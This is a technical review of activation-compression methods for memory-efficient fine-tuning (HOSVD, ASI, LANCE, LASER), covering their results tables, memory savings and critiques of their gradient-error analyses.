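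gradient for the weights = X^T G
gradient for the inputs = G W^T

The backward pass computes two gradients for a linear layer with input X. One updates the layer's weights, and the other is passed back to the previous layer. Only the weight gradient uses X, so the program has to keep X in memory until the backward pass reaches this layer. Convolutions work the same way, with the patches under the kernel as the rows of X.

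For a batch of 128 images, the input to ResNet-18's last convolutional layer has 128 × 512 × 7 × 7 = 3.2 million numbers, which take about 12 MB. Fine-tuning every layer requires storing over 1,000 MB of activations.

Here the forward pass uses the real activations and only the stored copy is approximate, whereas the other uses of approximation in this report replace the activations that later layers receive. The predictions at that step are therefore exact, and so is the gradient that goes back to earlier layers. (For a ReLU, this gradient requires storing only one bit per input, to record whether the input was positive.) The error affects the layer's own weight update and doesn't build up from layer to layer within a step. The weight gradient is therefore what needs to be faithful, although a poor update will change later predictions.

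### Higher-order SVD

A batch of feature maps has four dimensions, or modes: batch, channel, height and width. Higher-order SVD (HOSVD) compresses all four:

1. Unfold the array along each mode. For the channel mode, this gives a matrix with one row per channel and one column per image position, which is the activation matrix A turned on its side.
2. Run an SVD on each of the four matrices and keep the leading directions, K₁ to K₄ of them, in four factor matrices.
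3. Project the array onto the kept directions in every mode. The result is a small array called the core.

With B images, C channels, height H and width W, the number of stored values falls from BCHW to

K₁K₂K₃K₄ + BK₁ + CK₂ + HK₃ + WK₄

Keeping 16 batch directions, 64 channel directions and 4 each for height and width in the ResNet-18 layer would give a core of 16,384 numbers and factor matrices with 34,872. The total is 51,256, about 63 times fewer than the original. An ordinary SVD with one row per image and 16 directions would store 16 × (128 + 25,088) = 403,456 numbers, about 8 times fewer than the original, because each direction has an entry for every channel and position.

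### Decomposing the activations at every step

Nguyen, Quélennec and colleagues (2024), in *Activation Map Compression through Tensor Decomposition for Deep Learning*, run HOSVD on every batch. They set the share ε of the energy that each mode must keep, which determines the ranks. In one test, they train networks on half of ImageNet and fine-tune the last four convolutional layers on the other half. Each table cell gives accuracy, then peak activation memory. MCUNet is a small network for microcontrollers.

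| Network | Normal fine-tuning | Ordinary SVD, ε = 0.8 | HOSVD, ε = 0.8 | HOSVD, ε = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 65.8%; 28.7 MB | 65.2%; 14.8 MB | 63.9%; 0.7 MB | 64.8%; 1.9 MB |
| MCUNet | 64.7%; 19.5 MB | 64.5%; 10.6 MB | 63.9%; 0.9 MB | 64.4%; 2.5 MB |
| ResNet-18 | 71.5%; 30.6 MB | 71.1%; 20.0 MB | 70.5%; 2.9 MB | 71.1%; 8.0 MB |
| ResNet-34 | 72.2%; 24.5 MB | 71.8%; 14.7 MB | 71.1%; 1.1 MB | 71.9%; 3.2 MB |

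At ε = 0.8, HOSVD used 11 to 39 times less memory than normal fine-tuning and reduced accuracy by 0.8 to 1.9 points. Fine-tuning only four layers reduced accuracy more than HOSVD did. With MobileNetV2, normal fine-tuning of all layers reached 74.0%, 8.2 points more than with four layers, but used 1,652 MB. The memory HOSVD saves can be used to train more layers. On CIFAR-10, fine-tuning all 42 layers of MCUNet with HOSVD took less activation memory than fine-tuning only the last layer normally.

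The losses can be larger when the network labels every pixel. The score of one such network, FCN, fell from 43.5 to 30.9 at ε = 0.8 with ten layers fine-tuned.

If truncation keeps a share ε of the activations' energy, the error has the remaining 1 − ε, so the signal-to-noise ratio is 1/(1 − ε), or 5 at ε = 0.8. Nguyen and colleagues instead give 1/(1 − ε)², or 25, because they treat truncation as multiplying the activations by ε, although it keeps some directions whole and removes others. HOSVD can lose up to 1 − ε of the energy in each of four modes, so in the worst case the ratio at ε = 0.8 is 1.25.

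The weight gradient can have a far worse signal-to-noise ratio than the activations, although they conclude that the two ratios are the same. Suppose two images produce the activations (2, 0) and (0, 1), and we keep only the first channel, which has 80% of the energy. If the network already classifies the first image well, its output gradient may be close to 0, while the second image's is 1. The true weight gradient is then about (0, 1), but the approximate one is about (0, 0). This happens because the SVD favours large activations without accounting for the output gradients, which depend on what the network still has to learn.

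The main practical drawback is speed. HOSVD made the backward pass tens of times faster but the forward pass up to a thousand times slower, and training took 4.3 times as long overall.

### The shortcut method

Nguyen, Quélennec and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Low-rank Decomposition*, avoid the full decomposition with Activation Subspace Iteration (ASI). Before training, they try six values of ε on each layer and measure the Frobenius distance between the true and approximate weight gradients. They then search the combinations of ranks that fit a fixed memory budget for the one with the smallest total distance. The search is close to brute force, and four layers already allow 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations.

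ASI updates each factor matrix with one round of power iteration on several directions at once. It multiplies the directions from the previous training step by the new data and makes the results orthogonal again. One round is often enough because the weights, and therefore the activations, change little between steps. Starting from the previous directions instead of random ones raised MCUNet's accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 3.9 points on average.

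In the four-layer ImageNet test, ASI came within 0.4 points of HOSVD at ε = 0.8 and used slightly less memory. For MobileNetV2, ASI needed 32 billion operations per step, compared with 57 billion for normal fine-tuning and 5,895 billion for HOSVD. For MCUNet on photographs of cats and dogs, ASI used up to 120 times less memory than normal fine-tuning at similar accuracy. Fine-tuning the last five layers of TinyLlama, a language model with about a billion parameters, took 1.7 MB of activation memory instead of 4,352 MB, about 2,500 times less. Accuracy on a set of yes-or-no questions fell from 67.8% to 66.3%.

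ASI doesn't always match the accuracy of the full decomposition, HOSVD. Fine-tuning four layers of MCUNet on CIFAR-100 gave 54.9% accuracy normally, 49.7% with HOSVD and 42.3% with ASI.

### LANCE and the projected gradient

Apolinario and Roy (2025), in *LANCE*, fit the directions only once. They run 100 calibration batches through the trained network, keep enough directions in each mode to capture 70% of the energy, and use those directions throughout fine-tuning.

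To see what this does to the gradient, consider the channel mode alone. Let the columns of V be the kept channel directions and let P = VV^T be the projection onto them. The program stores XP instead of X, so the weight gradient becomes

(XP)^T G = P X^T G

The gradient computed from the approximated activations is Pg, where g = X^T G is the true gradient and P projects orthogonally onto the kept directions. The dot product of Pg and g equals ‖Pg‖², which can't be negative, so a small enough step against Pg reduces the loss unless Pg is zero.

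The lost part, g − Pg, is the update for input directions outside the subspace, so the weights for those directions never change. If the loss can be reduced only by changing those weights, as in the two-image example, training stops even though the true gradient isn't zero. Apolinario and Roy derive a limit on how much gradient can remain when training stops, but they assume that little of the gradient lies outside the subspace.

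LANCE also uses this restriction when a network learns a series of tasks. It chooses each new task's channel directions at right angles to the main directions of earlier tasks, so new updates barely change the layer's output on old inputs. On CIFAR-100 split into tasks, LANCE averaged 71.5% accuracy with 2.3 MB of memory, while the most accurate method reached 77.2% with 33.8 MB.

The proof doesn't cover the other three modes, because projecting the batch or the positions mixes different rows of X before the multiplication with G. Suppose a layer has one weight, two images give it the inputs 1 and 3, and the output gradients are −2 and 1. The true weight gradient is 1 × (−2) + 3 × 1 = 1. If we keep only the average batch direction, both inputs become 2. That preserves 80% of the energy, but the gradient becomes 2 × (−2) + 2 × 1 = −2, so the update goes the wrong way. A fixed batch direction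 is a particular concern because images arrive in random order, so the fifth image in one batch is unrelated to the fifth in the next.

In practice, the approximate gradients stayed within about 70 degrees of the true ones, and a small enough step still reduces the loss at any angle below 90 degrees. But if the approximate gradient were an exact projection of the true one, an angle of 70 degrees would mean that it kept only 12% of the true gradient's squared norm. At the same learning rate, a small step would then reduce the loss only about an eighth as much as a step using the true gradient.

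### How much memory does LANCE save?

The table compares HOSVD at every step with LANCE's fixed directions, again with four layers fine-tuned. Each cell gives HOSVD's accuracy, then LANCE's, except in the last column, which compares LANCE's memory use with that of normal fine-tuning.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | CUB birds | Memory saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCUNet | 75.6% → 76.2% | 52.3% → 52.6% | 31.7% → 30.9% | 135–195 times |
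| MobileNetV2 | 89.0% → 89.0% | 69.3% → 68.8% | 60.3% → 61.2% | 338–383 times |
| ResNet-18 | 93.2% → 92.9% | 75.4% → 75.7% | 59.3% → 59.5% | 45–55 times |
| ResNet-34 | 93.8% → 93.6% | 76.0% → 75.9% | 62.3% → 63.0% | 48–61 times |

Fitting the directions once did about as well as refitting them at every step. Compared with normal fine-tuning on CIFAR-100, LANCE lost 1.4 points of accuracy with ResNet-18 and 1.6 with ResNet-34, but 5.9 with MobileNetV2. When only two layers of MobileNetV2 were fine-tuned, LANCE lost 12.7 points, far more than the 2% that Apolinario and Roy give as the general limit.

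Their headline saving of up to 250 times counts only the activations of the fine-tuned layers, and they estimated it with a formula instead of measuring it. It also applies to small networks with batches of 128 images. With batches of four, which are more realistic for a tiny device, the saving for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 was only 9 to 13 times, partly because the channel directions take up the same space regardless of batch size. On CIFAR-100, with batches of four and four fine-tuned layers, accuracy fell from 79.0% to 73.1%. The saving also depends on the images. When they fine-tuned ResNets on half of ImageNet, LANCE reduced memory by at most about four times.

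The evidence on speed conflicts. On a Raspberry Pi 5, Nguyen and colleagues found ASI 1.56 times faster than normal fine-tuning. On an older Raspberry Pi, Apolinario and Roy found ASI slower than normal fine-tuning, and normal fine-tuning 3% to 9% slower than LANCE. Both groups used MCUNet, CIFAR-10 and batches of 128, so the difference probably comes from the hardware or the code.

### Do the directions stay right as the weights change?

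For fine-tuning, the table suggests they mostly do, and the angles between LANCE's gradients and the true ones stabilized during training. But this is a mild test, because the first fine-tuned layer receives its input from frozen layers, so its activations can't drift, and later layers have only a few changing layers before them.

Even then, the activations change somewhat. When Nguyen and colleagues fine-tuned the last four layers of MCUNet, the number of directions needed to keep a fixed share of the energy rose at first and later fell. A subspace of fixed size would therefore capture a smaller share of the energy in the middle of training.

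*Efficient Resource-Constrained Training of Transformers via Subspace Optimization* (Nguyen, Tartaglione and Nguyen, 2025) reports more stability in a vision transformer, where the number of directions needed for each weight matrix hardly changed during fine-tuning. That result concerns weights, not activations, and the directions could rotate while their number stays the same. The paper's method still updates its directions at every step. It also compresses the weights, so its forward pass is no longer exact.

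Training from scratch is harder because the initial activations come from random weights. In *LASER*, Çakar, Raghu and Zheng (2026) trained a small transformer that applies the same block 24 times to solve mazes. Even when they recomputed the best directions at every step, a fixed number of directions reproduced the activations less accurately in the middle of training. Since the directions were up to date, the activations must have spread over more dimensions. Directions fitted at the start would have the same problem and would probably also be outdated. Çakar and colleagues didn't test LANCE, and Apolinario and Roy leave training from scratch to future work.

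LASER instead updates its directions with one round of power iteration per step. If they capture less than about 90% of the energy, it adds more directions, and if that isn't enough, it runs a full SVD. This reduced activation memory from 2.85 GB to 1.14 GB. Most of the saving came from one much wider set of activations, because the approximations for nearly all layers with 512 channels grew back to almost full rank and saved nothing. The compressed model solved 70% of mazes and the original 62%, but each figure varied by about 36 points between training runs, so five runs were too few to rule out a real loss. LASER also compresses the inputs of non-linear operations, which makes the gradients sent to earlier layers approximate as well, and those errors can build up.

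Recomputing the directions for every batch keeps them from becoming outdated. *Memory-Efficient Fine-Tuning via Low-Rank Activation Compression* (2025) does this during each forward pass with an approximate SVD that takes little compute. Random directions would take even less compute and can't become outdated, but the paper shows that with only a few random directions, the error can be about as large as the activations.
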